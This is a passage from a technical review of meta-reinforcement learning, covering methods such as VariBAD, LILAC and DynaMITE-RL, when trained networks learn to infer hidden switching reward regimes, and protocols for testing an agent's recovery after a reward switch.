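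With the best of ten random starting points, LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) and Transformers (the type behind most language models) were near-optimal under both rules, and a plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error under one of them. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned the schedule and predicted every switch, matching an algorithm that was given the segment boundaries.

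Performance fell, but did not collapse, when the networks processed sequences longer than those in training, up to 4,096 digits. Networks trained under one boundary rule and tested under another lost accuracy much as the exact algorithm for the first rule did, which suggests that they had learned the same assumptions.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about switching rewards. The networks only made predictions, so they never had to choose an action that would reveal the regime. Every segment also had a fresh random value, so the networks had to detect changes but never had to recognise a returning regime.

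### VariBAD: a belief the policy can read

In the basic recipe, the network learns both to infer the regime and to act on it from the reward alone. VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, separates the two jobs. It describes each task by a short list of numbers, m, which the network has to infer.

A recurrent encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in m. These represent the agent's belief, with variances that are large when the agent has little information and shrink as it gets more. A decoder takes a value of m, a state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next state. The policy receives the current state together with the means and variances, so its actions can depend on the agent's uncertainty.

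At each step t, the encoder and decoder train to maximise

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | τ_:t) ‖ q(m | τ_:t−1))

q is the encoder's belief, and τ_:t is the history up to step t. τ is the whole trajectory, including steps the agent has not yet reached. The first term is high when values of m drawn from the current belief let the decoder predict τ. Because the decoder has to predict future steps, the encoder must extract whatever information in the history is relevant to later rewards. The second term discourages the belief from changing more than the new evidence justifies.

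The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually did not need to adjust the encoder using the reward signal. Leaving out that adjustment made training faster and stopped the two objectives from interfering. After training, they discard the decoder and freeze the rest.

Besides the grid search described earlier, the experiments included four simulated robot tasks. The robot had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed, or control a body with unknown physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, but RL² was less stable and did worse on one of the direction tasks. PEARL, a method close to posterior sampling, began to do well only in the third episode.

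VariBAD has a practical advantage over RL² because researchers can inspect the agent's belief by checking what reward the decoder predicts for any action. In the grid task, the predicted chance of reward dropped to zero for each cell the agent visited before finding the goal.

### LILAC: regimes that change between episodes

VariBAD assumes each task is drawn independently, so what it learned in one episode doesn't help it predict the next regime. LILAC, which Xie and colleagues designed for the dynamic-parameter MDP, learns how the regime changes from one episode to the next.

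After each episode, an inference network reads the full record of the episode and summarises the regime as a vector z. A decoder provides the network's training signal, much as in VariBAD. A second, recurrent network learns to predict the next z from the earlier ones. At the start of a new episode, the agent samples a z from that prediction, and the policy uses it until the episode ends.

LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three standard algorithms in all four test environments. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target it could not observe, which moved 0.5 radians around a circle after every episode of 150 steps. The others varied the wind and the required speed for a running robot, the load on a four-legged robot, and the disturbances acting on an agent that collected food. Two of the standard algorithms, soft actor-critic and PPO, settled on behaviour that averaged over the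 conditions, as Q-learning does with the two graders. The third tried to infer the conditions from the first steps of each new episode, with little success, and its reward rose and fell as the target moved around the circle.

LILAC performed similarly when the target moved in steps of 0.2 to 0.8 radians, and it did as well as soft actor-critic when the target was stationary. But a target moving around a circle is almost perfectly predictable. If a grader's preference for the next conversation were decided by a coin toss, LILAC would guess one preference and act on it for the whole conversation, because it never revises z partway through. Xie and colleagues suggest adding such revisions. The policy also receives one sampled z without any measure of uncertainty, so LILAC is closer to posterior sampling than to a Bayes-adaptive policy.

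The weights kept training while the environment changed, so the experiments do not isolate adaptation through context. But soft actor-critic, which also kept training, could not adapt fast enough without the predicted z.

### DynaMITE-RL: regimes that change without notice

Liang and colleagues built DynaMITE-RL for regimes that change partway through an episode. They show VariBAD's problem on a 5 × 5 grid with two marked cells. Only one of these cells gives a reward at any time, and the rewarding cell changes from one session to the next. VariBAD finds the first rewarding cell and stays there after the reward moves to the other.

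It fails even though its training included such changes. Its objective fits one value of m to the whole trajectory, and no single value can explain a cell that gives a reward in one session and nothing in the next. Its update also starts from the previous belief without allowing for a switch. It resembles the agent in the latent MDP example, which had built up odds of 17 million to 1 by the time its grader changed.

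DynaMITE-RL makes three changes:

- The encoder also estimates the probability that the session has just ended, and a learned model predicts the new session's m from the old one. This does the work of the switching step in the exact belief update.
- The decoder has to reconstruct only the steps that the encoder assigns to the current session. Liang and colleagues call this masking.
- A consistency loss penalises the belief for moving away from where it will stand at the end of the session. If δ_t is the KL distance between the belief at step t and that final belief, the penalty is max(δ_{t+1} − δ_t, 0).

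They compared it with five other methods on six tasks. Average rewards per episode for three of the methods were:

| Task | What changes | RL² | VariBAD | DynaMITE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Which goal pays | 33.4 | 31.8 | 42.9 |
| Two-jointed arm | Target position | −150.6 | −102.4 | −8.4 |
| Running robot | Direction | −420.0 | −242.5 | −68.5 |
| Running robot | Speed | −513.2 | −363.5 | −146.0 |
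| Running robot | Speed and wind | −493.5 | −188.5 | −42.8 |
| Assistive robot | Where a person itches | 50.4 | 81.8 | 231.2 |

The RL² column shows that the basic recipe fell far short of the optimum on these harder tasks. This is surprising because in theory the recipe needs no modification for switching regimes, since its optimum already takes them into account, and Wang and colleagues' network did track a switching bandit. The recipe seems to fail the second of Genewein and colleagues' conditions, that training must find the solution.

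Most of DynaMITE-RL's improvement over an older method comes from modelling how regimes change. When trained on stored data, the complete method earned 225.5 on the itch task, compared with 72.5 for the older method and 245.3 for an agent that knew the goal. DynaMITE-RL earned 74.1 without the model of session changes and 105.8 without the consistency loss.

Liang and colleagues also varied the probability that the target speed would change at each of the running task's 400 steps. When the speed never changed, DynaMITE-RL did slightly better than VariBAD. As changes became more frequent, VariBAD's reward fell sharply and DynaMITE-RL's fell less. When the speed changed at every step, the two did equally well.

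The consistency loss may work better on these tasks than it would with a noisy grader. Liang and colleagues justify it by saying that each observation within a session can only add information. That holds on average, but a correct belief can still move the wrong way for a step. When a short answer earns 0 by bad luck, the exact belief in regime 1 should fall from 0.93 to 0.75, and if it later recovers, the loss will have penalised a correct update. Rewards in the grid and robot tasks are much less noisy, so this would rarely have happened there.

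### Choices for the designer

If regimes differ only in their rewards, the network needs the reward as an input, even though deployment may not supply it. Suppose a network has learned the optimal policy for the switching grader, but in deployment nobody scores its answers, so the software sets the reward input to zero. Because the network has learned to treat a zero as a failure, it would change length after every answer, and its answers would average 0.5 if they were scored. A separate input that marks whether a score is present, with some unscored conversations in training, would let the network learn to tell a missing score from a failure.

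Clearing the memory returns the network to its prior, which is right when each task is drawn independently. If the same grader carries on into the next conversation, clearing the memory discards what the network has inferred about it, and the network's first answer would earn 0.5 on average instead of about 0.70. Duan and colleagues keep the memory across several episodes of one task for this reason. Where regimes persist only sometimes, the designer can keep the memory and mark the boundary in the input, so that the network learns how strongly a boundary predicts a change of regime.

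The training sequences should contain the kind of switching expected in deployment. Training only on fixed regimes gives a network no incentive to discount old evidence, and a network trained only on switches that follow a strict schedule may learn the schedule. Varying the switching rate between episodes, as in Wang and colleagues' bandit, creates an incentive to infer the rate from experience. Training sequences should also be about as long as those in deployment, because the networks in Genewein and colleagues' tests performed worse on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

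RL² doesn't train the belief directly, and VariBAD trains it through predictions. If a simulator provides the true regime, a designer can use the simpler method of training a network to predict the regime from the history. The usual logarithmic loss is minimised when the network outputs the exact belief. Zintgraf and colleagues mention work by Humplik and colleagues that uses task labels in this way. The label should serve only as a training target, because a policy that receives it as an input during training will learn to depend on information it won't have later.

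Using the labels to train the policy too, by having it imitate an expert who knows the regime, produces Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal behaviour, as Ortega and colleagues show. An expert who knows the grader's preference never asks about it, so the imitator doesn't learn to ask either.

### Language-model agents

A language model's context works as a memory, which is the main thing this training method requires. Genewein and colleagues point out that documents often change topic without an explicit marker, so a model trained to predict text benefits from inferring the current topic. They suspect this partly explains why language models can learn from examples in a prompt and why planted text can hijack them.

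*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive idea to mathematical reasoning. The hidden variable is which answer to a problem is correct. During training, the model writes five solutions to each problem, and the hypotheses are the answers it reaches plus the known correct answer. Each reasoning step gets credit for its weighted value under every hypothesis. The weight is the probability the model currently gives to that answer, multiplied by exp(−|r − r_i|) for each earlier step, where r is the observed reward and r_i is the reward that hypothesis i predicts. A hypothesis whose prediction is off by 0.5 on one step keeps 61% of its weight. The model therefore gets less credit for persisting with an approach that its rewards have contradicted.

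In a small experiment, a model had to write one of three symbols three times in a row, and the prompt indicated which. It was trained on two of the symbols and tested on the third. With standard training, the model memorised the two solutions and failed on the third symbol, whereas the Bayes-adaptive version learned to try one triple after another until one worked.

The method improved accuracy slightly on four sets of mathematics problems. Three open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters achieved average accuracies of 60.3%, 65.1% and 59.3% with the method, compared with 59.6%, 64.5% and 58.9% with the better of two standard training methods for each model. The savings in tokens (word fragments) were larger. In tests on the smallest model, the method needed up to 39% fewer tokens than one standard method and 50% fewer than the other.

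Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can earn exponentially more reward than a fixed one. In their proof, the agent searches a branching tree for the one rewarded endpoint, and learns from the reward when it has reached a wrong one. A model solving a mathematics problem in deployment gets no such signal and can rely only on its own written reasoning. This may be why the measured accuracy gains are much smaller than the theorem allows.

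*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that gives the agent real feedback between attempts at the same task. The model gets up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the record of the attempt and the reflection stay in its context for the next one. The weights do not change between attempts.

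The training objective makes early exploration worthwhile by passing credit backwards. An action in attempt n earns its discounted reward within that attempt plus

Σ_{k>n} γ^(k−n) g_k

where g_k is the total reward of a later attempt k and γ is 0.6. A first attempt that fails but makes the second succeed therefore earns 0.6 of a success. In ordinary training it would earn nothing. The reflection itself trains on the reward of the attempt that follows it.

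Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks that included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the game Minesweeper and a simulated web shop. LaMer's success rates on these three were 11, 14 and 19 percentage points higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts per training update. Asking an untrained model to reflect helped very little. In Minesweeper, it raised the success rate within three attempts from 8.6% to 9.8%, so the benefit depends on training the model to use what it writes.

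Both methods train a model to find out something it does not know, but the reward never changes during training. The correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same while the model works on it, and every LaMer attempt starts from the same position in the same task. Like VariBAD's tasks, these are latent MDPs. A LaMer trial also ends at the first success, so the agent never sees a successful plan stop working. If the mines moved between attempts, the agent would still recommend previously safe squares in its reflections, and its training would not have taught it to question them.

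## When training produces regime inference and when it produces a fixed policy

Meta-training favours whichever policy earns the most reward across the training tasks. That can be a fixed policy if the regimes call for the same behaviour, or if identifying the current regime would lose more reward than knowing it would gain. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) calculated when adapting earns more reward in a small problem, then checked whether trained networks adapt in the same cases.

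### When adapting pays

The agent chooses between two options, or arms, over a lifetime of T steps. The safe arm always gives 0. The uncertain arm has an average reward μ, which stays fixed for the lifetime but differs between tasks, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual rewards from that arm vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. The problem is therefore defined by how much tasks differ (σ_p), how noisy the feedback is (σ_l), and how long the agent has (T).

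Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that tries the uncertain arm n times, forms an estimate μ̂ of its average, and uses the better-looking arm for the remaining T − n steps. Never trying the uncertain arm earns 0, so the expected gain from adapting is

G(n) = −n + (T − n) E[μ · P(μ̂ > 0)]

where P(μ̂ > 0) is the probability, for a given μ, that the estimate comes out positive. Each trial costs 1 on average because the uncertain arm's mean across tasks is −1. Afterwards the agent earns μ per step if its estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. The best number of trials is the n that maximises G, or zero if no n makes G positive.

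Without noise, a single trial reveals μ, and each later step earns the larger of μ and 0. The expected value of that is

σ_p φ(1/σ_p) − Φ(−1/σ_p)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This comes to 0.083 per step when σ_p is 1 and 0.0042 when it is 0.5.

| Task spread σ_p | Steps T | Cost of the trial | Expected later reward | Net gain |
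|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

With a spread of 0.5, trying the uncertain arm raises average reward only in lifetimes longer than about 237 steps. In shorter lifetimes, the fixed policy is best on average. In the 2.3% of tasks where the uncertain arm is better, an adaptive agent would earn about 19 more than the fixed policy over 100 steps, but it would lose about 1 in each of the other tasks, so its average reward would be lower.

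Noise makes adapting less worthwhile. With σ_p = 1 and T = 100, noise of σ_l = 1 reduces the best achievable gain from 7.2 to about 2.3, which is reached with two trials. With σ_l = 2, no value of n gives a positive gain. The formula can underestimate the gain from adapting when feedback is noisy, because it fixes n in advance, and an agent that could stop after a discouraging first result would do at least as well.

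### What trained networks learn

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on this bandit with the basic recipe, using a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l and several lifetimes. They measured exploration by giving each trained network new bandits in which the safe arm was better and counting how often it chose the other arm.

As the theory predicted, networks explored where exploring earns more reward and always chose the safe arm elsewhere, and the exploring region grew with the lifetime. The boundary between the two regions was sharp. At the boundary, the adaptive and fixed policies earn the same reward but behave very differently, so a small change in the training tasks can replace one with the other.

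A network from the non-exploring region kept choosing the safe arm on a test bandit where the uncertain arm was better. Its memory settled into the same state whichever arm was better, whereas an adaptive network's memory settled into a different state for each case. The non-exploring network could not correct itself because it took only the safe arm and so received only rewards of zero.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights, on tasks where the theory slightly favours adapting. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while the others explored to varying degrees. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. One training run near the boundary is therefore weak evidence about what a training set-up produces, and an average over several runs may not match any of the individual networks.

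The same pattern appeared in a 6 × 6 grid with three hidden objects. The least valuable object was always in the same place, the second most valuable could be in any of 5 places, and the most valuable in any of 11. When the agent reached an object, it received that object's reward and returned to the start, while the objects stayed in place. Networks trained with very short lifetimes learned a fixed route to the least valuable object. With longer lifetimes they searched for the second most valuable object, and with the longest they also searched for the most valuable one. The adaptive networks also went back to the nearby object when too few steps remained to reach a better one.

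These strategies did not transfer well between lifetimes. A network's reward per step fell as the test lifetime became longer or shorter than the training lifetime. So an agent trained on short conversations may behave as a fixed policy in long ones, even though adapting would increase its reward there.

In all these experiments, the task stayed the same throughout each lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that if rewards changed, the time over which they stay correlated would play the role of the lifetime. The safe-or-risky example fits this idea, because trying the risky option was no longer worthwhile once spells of the good regime were short enough.

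Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied this persistence directly. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so it lasted n episodes on average. The agent was a small open language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from the record of past actions, observations and rewards. On the scale below, 0 is the score of random choice and 1 that of an agent that knows the task:

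| Mean episodes per task | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Part of the decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect learner has less time to use what it learns. Thompson sampling fell from 0.61 to about zero on the same bandits. When every episode brought a new task, past rewards carried no information about the current task, and the trained agent did no better than chance.

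### When training misses a policy that pays

Networks can also settle on a fixed policy when adapting would earn far more reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) used a bandit with one arm that always gave 0.5. The other arms averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gave much more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned about 123, while four of five networks trained with RL² learned to pull only the 0.5 arm and earned exactly 50.

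Exploring increases total reward only if the agent then acts reliably on what it found, which an untrained network can't do. Suppose a half-trained network in Lange and Sprekeler's noise-free bandit, with a spread of 1 and 100 steps, tries the uncertain arm once and then picks the better arm with probability q at each later step. Its expected total reward is above zero only if q exceeds about 0.94. If q is lower, the network is trained to stop exploring, so it never gets the experience it needs to learn to choose well. The same failure may explain some of the non-adaptive networks near Lange and Sprekeler's boundary.

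When Norman and Clune lowered the guaranteed reward to 0, exploring no longer meant giving up reward, and RL² did well. Exploring doesn't mean giving up reward in the grader example either.

Norman and Clune's remedy is to train two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploring policy is rewarded for how well the other performs using the information it gathered. After training, the agent explores for a set number of episodes and exploits for the rest. It earned about 128 on the bandit. This schedule would need changes to suit a reward that switches, because the agent never goes back to exploring.

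### Conditions to check

A designer can check six conditions before training. If any of them fails, regime inference is unlikely or useless, but meeting all six does not guarantee it, as Norman and Clune's bandit shows.

1. The regimes call for different actions. Lange and Sprekeler's theory and networks both support this condition, and they make it stricter: the differences must be large and common enough to repay the cost of finding out which regime is active.

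2. A cue reaches the agent's input. Without one, a network can only learn a fixed policy, which does no better than chance in the grader example or in the bandits of Wang and colleagues.

3. The cue arrives early enough to use. The effect of lifetime on the bandit and gridworld networks is evidence for this. When regimes switch, the active one must also outlast the time needed to identify it, which is an argument by analogy that Rentschler and Roberts's results support.

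4. The agent has memory, unless the cue is still visible when it acts. Genewein and colleagues' proof that a memoryless network can't match the Bayesian solution in general also extends to any network limited to a fixed number of recent observations, although a longer window should allow a better approximation. Cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced Rentschler and Roberts's bandit score from 0.70 to −0.05. In the gridworld, where episodes are longer, a cut to 256 tokens was enough to reduce it from 0.67 to 0.12. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a particularly clear case, a T-shaped maze in which an early cue indicates the correct turn. Agents with memory followed the cue on every task, while an agent without it turned the same way every time.

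5. The same weights meet several regimes during training, with little time between them. The case for this is partly an argument about how training works and partly an experiment on prediction tasks.

6. The regimes are varied enough that a general rule beats memorised responses. Experiments support this too, but it matters mainly when deployment will bring regimes that training did not.

### When one regime lasts for many updates

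A regime's duration matters on two time scales, the sequence of events in the agent's context and the sequence of updates to its weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) separates these time scales by grouping related examples within the context while mixing them across updates, or the reverse. Inference is more valuable when a regime lasts a long time within the context, because early evidence stays useful, but it can become unnecessary when a regime lasts for many updates.

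In the version of the grader example with 20 answers per conversation, each conversation has one grader with a fixed preference. Suppose a designer trains the network for 10,000 updates on graders who all prefer short answers, then for 10,000 on graders who all prefer long ones. In the first stretch, always writing briefly earns 0.80 per answer. A policy that infers the preference afresh in each conversation from its scores earns about 0.76, because it makes mistakes before it has identified the preference. Training therefore favours the fixed policy and may erode an existing ability to infer the regime.

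When the preference changes, the network does badly until further updates teach it to write long answers. No update rewards it for telling the two kinds of grader apart. If every batch contained both kinds, either fixed policy would earn 0.50 and the inferring policy would still earn 0.76, so training would favour inference throughout.

This argument assumes that the weights can change substantially within one stretch. If they change very little, the network averages over several stretches, much as if the designer had mixed them. The outcome therefore depends on how long a regime lasts relative to how fast the weights change, and can't be predicted from the number of days or conversations alone.

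Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested this directly in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They trained small Transformers to label handwritten characters as 0 or 1. Each prompt included another image of the same character with a label, so the network could either copy that label or store the right one in its weights. During training, each character's correct label flipped with a fixed probability at every update, and the label in the prompt was wrong some of the time. To see which source a trained network relied on, they gave it prompts whose labels were unrelated to the current correct ones.

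When labels lasted fewer than about 40 updates on average, whether the networks copied from the prompt depended mainly on how reliable the prompts were, with reliable prompts leading to copying. When labels barely changed, the networks generally relied on their weights. In a second task, predicting points on a sine wave from ten examples, the networks likewise used the examples less the more slowly the wave changed across updates.

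The one exception was that the character networks kept copying from the prompt when it was always right, even though the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues' explanation is that copying a label is easier to learn than memorising 1,623 of them. In a related experiment with slowly changing labels, reducing the number of characters to 100 made networks memorise first and switch to copying only later.

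In the grader example, the policy "always write briefly" is very easy to store in the weights, while inference requires the network to remember and combine noisy scores. By Ku and colleagues' reasoning, the fixed policy should therefore appear first, and long stretches of one preference would probably keep it in place. Their test doesn't establish this for reinforcement learning, because the networks didn't have to choose actions to get their examples.

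Their results also show that a network's strategy partway through training may not last. With fixed labels and imperfect prompts, the character networks first copied from the prompt, then gradually came to rely on their weights. The sine-wave networks shifted in the opposite direction when the wave changed at a moderate rate.

Continued training sometimes resembles inference. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues trained networks on tasks that alternated in long, unannounced blocks. Each network combined the outputs of several sets of weights, each output scaled by a number called a gate. In the ordinary version, training overwrote the weights in every block. When the gates could change faster than the weights and had to stay positive and bounded, each set of weights specialised in one task, and the network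 switched tasks by adjusting its gates. It recovered faster after each successive switch, and longer blocks led to more specialisation.

Gradient descent updates those gates, however, so the network needs training errors to adjust when the task changes. If both the gates and the weights were frozen, it would no longer adjust.

A small drop in performance at a switch can mislead in the same way. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept training agents as one set of tasks replaced another. In a task that involved moving and combining objects, the success rate fell by about 0.95 at the switch when the first set had 1 task, and by about 0.5 when it had 1,000. The agents saw a description of each goal, and much of what they had learned applied to the new tasks, so they could start well without inferring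 a hidden regime. In another environment, with a longer series of changes, very diverse training made it harder for agents to learn new tasks.

### How varied the regimes must be

Research on task variety grew out of attempts to explain why language models can learn from examples in a prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label a character after reading eight labelled ones. The networks used the context more when the same character appeared several times in a sequence, when training included more kinds of character, and when a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one. The last condition resembles a hidden regime, because a network that has memorized a character's possible labels still needs the current sequence to tell which one applies.

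Networks that used the context more usually remembered the training labels less well. They did both well when a few characters were very common and many were rare, a pattern also found in natural language. In these experiments, Transformers learned to use the context but recurrent networks of similar size did not. Recurrent networks can still learn to adapt when each training episode presents a new task, as Lange and Sprekeler's did.

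*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) distinguishes between memorising answers, identifying which known task is present, and learning a general method for new tasks. It finds that the number of training tasks and the size of the model determine which of these a network learns. The first two can both be called "memorisation", but a network that memorises answers has a fixed policy, while one that identifies known tasks is already inferring the regime. That may be enough when there are only a few recurring regimes.

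Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many different training tasks it took for Transformers to go from recognising known tasks to solving new ones. Their Transformers predicted numbers from up to 16 examples of a linear relationship with eight unknown coefficients. With fewer than about 16,000 to 32,000 different relationships in training, further training brought the network closer to exact Bayesian inference over those relationships alone, so it did well on them and badly on new ones. With more, further training brought it closer to ridge regression, a standard method that works for any set of coefficients.

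The low-diversity networks still used the evidence in their context, but they had learned that only certain tasks were possible. If there are only two graders, one who prefers short answers and one who prefers long ones, that assumption is correct, and training on those two regimes is enough to teach it. The assumption would fail if the graders in training wanted either 20 or 500 words and a grader in deployment wanted 150. The network would probably treat the new grader as a confusing example of one of the old ones.

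Later work confirms the general pattern but gives no universal threshold for the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it tests, including sequences of balls drawn from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates the threshold at about 7,000 tasks. Below it, a network can learn the general method and later fall back on memorised tasks. The paper hypothesises that this never happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks to cross the threshold, and that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, lowered that number.

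More variety can also lower performance on the training tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), as the pool grew from 24 tasks to 192, one type of learner got better at new tasks but worse at familiar ones. Another type, which could learn its own features, mainly improved on new tasks. All these experiments test prediction, so they don't show how many reward functions an agent would need to train on before it could handle a new one.

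How regimes are paired with questions matters as well as how many regimes there are. If legal questions always come from graders who like long answers and arithmetic questions from graders who like short ones, a network can earn full reward by matching length to subject and ignoring its scores. Adding more subjects, each tied to one preference, would only give the network more pairs to memorise. For the network to earn more reward by using the scores, training must present the same question under different preferences.

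When rewards can switch, some of those changes of preference must also happen within a single context. Otherwise, training does not teach the network to discount old evidence. Run and Ding point out that a frozen model that fails after a reward switch may therefore have enough capacity and lack only the right training.

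## Testing whether a trained agent follows the current regime

A high average reward is weak evidence that an agent follows the regime. Suppose a test starts with 75 answers in regime 1, where the grader prefers short answers, and then switches without notice to regime 2 for 20 more. A fixed policy and the repeat-or-switch rule would earn these average rewards per answer:

| | Before the switch | First answer after it | Later answers | Whole test |
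|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Repeat or switch | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The overall averages match only because regime 1 lasts so much longer. If the experimenter had stopped before the switch, the fixed policy would have looked better. After the switch, the fixed policy never recovers, while the repeat-or-switch rule recovers by the second answer.

### The switch-and-recover protocol

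An experimenter who controls the reward can look for this difference directly. The following procedure adapts one that Run and Ding propose:

1. Freeze the weights, so that the agent can adapt only through its memory or context.
2. Run the agent in regime 1 until its reward levels off.
3. Switch to regime 2 at a random step, without notice and without clearing the agent's history. Record how far the reward drops and how long it takes to recover.
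4. Switch back to regime 1 and record the second recovery.
5. Repeat with many different switch times, starting half of the runs in regime 2.

The agent needs to keep its history across the switch. Otherwise, it would have no old evidence to discount, and an agent like VariBAD, which adapts well at the start of an episode but gets stuck when the goal moves, might pass the test.

Run and Ding define the recovery time as the smallest k for which

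(1/w) Σ_i J_{τ+k+i} ≥ α (1/w) Σ_i J*_{τ+k+i}

where i runs from 0 to w − 1. Here τ is the step at which the regime switches, J_t is the agent's performance at step t, and J*_t is that of the best policy for the current regime. The agent has recovered once its average over w steps reaches a fraction α of the best possible.

The choice of α affects which agents count as having recovered. In the grader example J* is 0.8, so an α of 0.9 requires an average of 0.72. The repeat-or-switch rule never exceeds 0.68 and would count as never recovering. Comparing the agent with its own level before the switch avoids this problem, but a policy that chooses by coin toss would then appear to recover at once, because its performance never drops. Reporting the whole curve is safer.

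The curve from a single switch is mostly noise, because each choice earns either 0 or 1. Averaging over 500 switches reduces the standard error of each point to about 0.02. The experimenter can roughly halve that by scoring each choice by its expected reward, 0.8 or 0.2, instead of its random outcome.

The exact belief update gives a benchmark for how quickly an agent can recover after a switch. An agent that uses this update, assumes a switching rate of 0.05, and is as sure of regime 1 as it can be changes to long answers after two failures in a row. Its first two answers after a switch both fail 64% of the time, and in those cases its third answer has the preferred length.

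An agent that is slow to change its behaviour after a switch may still have detected it. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* explains that earlier accounts of why animals find such reversals hard emphasised the difficulty of suppressing a previously rewarded response. More recent accounts emphasise the difficulty of learning that hidden states exist and inferring the current one. If a network also predicts its reward, the experimenter can check whether the predictions change before the behaviour does.

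The return to regime 1 is most informative when the agent has to discover what each regime rewards. Suppose there are ten answer formats and each regime reliably rewards only one. Finding the right format takes five or six tries on average the first time. When the regime returns, an agent that remembers the format can use it immediately. An agent that relies only on its latest rewards has to search again, even if it handled the first switch well. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing memory both when the agent should discard old evidence and when it should recover it.

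### The same situation with different histories

A recovery curve shows that behaviour changed after the switch, but not which part of the agent's input caused the change. Run and Ding's context-contrast score isolates the effect of the history. The experimenter gives the agent the same observation o with two different histories, C and C′, and measures

Δ(o; C, C′) = D(π_θ(· | o, C) ‖ π_θ(· | o, C′))

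where D is a measure of the distance between two sets of action probabilities, such as total variation. The score is zero if the history makes no difference.

The change in behavior must also improve the reward, so a large score is not sufficient. If C contains better evidence about the current regime than C′, the agent should earn more with C. Suppose the grader is in regime 2. In history C, two short answers both earned 0, and in C′ they both earned 1. An agent that updates its belief correctly writes a long answer after C and a short one after C′, so its score is 1, the maximum. An agent that does the opposite, switching after a 1 and repeating after a 0, also scores 1. But after C, the accurate history, the first agent's expected reward is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2.

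The two histories contain the same answers and differ only in the scores. A language model may copy the length of earlier answers in the prompt, but copying would produce the same length in both cases, so it can't explain a difference in length.

To measure how much outdated evidence misleads an agent, Run and Ding compare its performance with and without that evidence:

S_stale = J(valid history) − J(valid history plus stale history)

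In the grader example, let the valid history be three short answers that each earned 0 in regime 2. The stale history is 20 earlier answers from regime 1, of which 16 had outcomes that favoured regime 1. The expected rewards for the next answer are:

| History | Always short | Assumes the regime never changes | Assumes a switching rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valid only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
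| Stale and valid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| S_stale | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The fixed policy gets a perfect S_stale score of 0 because it ignores all evidence, so the score is meaningful only alongside the gain from valid history. That gain is 0 for the fixed policy and 0.3 for the other two agents.

Run and Ding advise making the two histories identical apart from the stale material, for example by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. Otherwise the agent may do worse with the stale material simply because that history is longer. They also recommend using stale evidence that was strong in its original regime, since weak evidence is easy to ignore.

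An experimenter can test how an agent weighs old evidence by varying how many answers from before the switch it sees. An agent that assumes the regime never changes takes longer to recover the more old answers it sees, while the recovery time of an agent that allows for switches stops growing after a few. If an agent fails with the full history but succeeds when the experimenter removes everything before the switch, it can infer the regime but can't tell which evidence is out of date.

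### Regime inference or gradual value learning

A frozen network could pass many of these tests without inferring a regime. It might instead use gradual value learning, keeping a running estimate of each length's reward in its memory and revising only the estimate for the length it has just tried. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* uses weekends to illustrate the difference. People don't relearn the value of going to work each Saturday morning, because they know that the situation has changed.

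The two kinds of agent differ in how they rate an option they have not tried since the switch. Suppose both have spent a long time in regime 1 and then write short answers that earn 0. The value learner here moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The table gives each agent's expected reward for the two lengths:

| Failures in a row | Inferring agent: short | Inferring agent: long | Value learner: short | Value learner: long |
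|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

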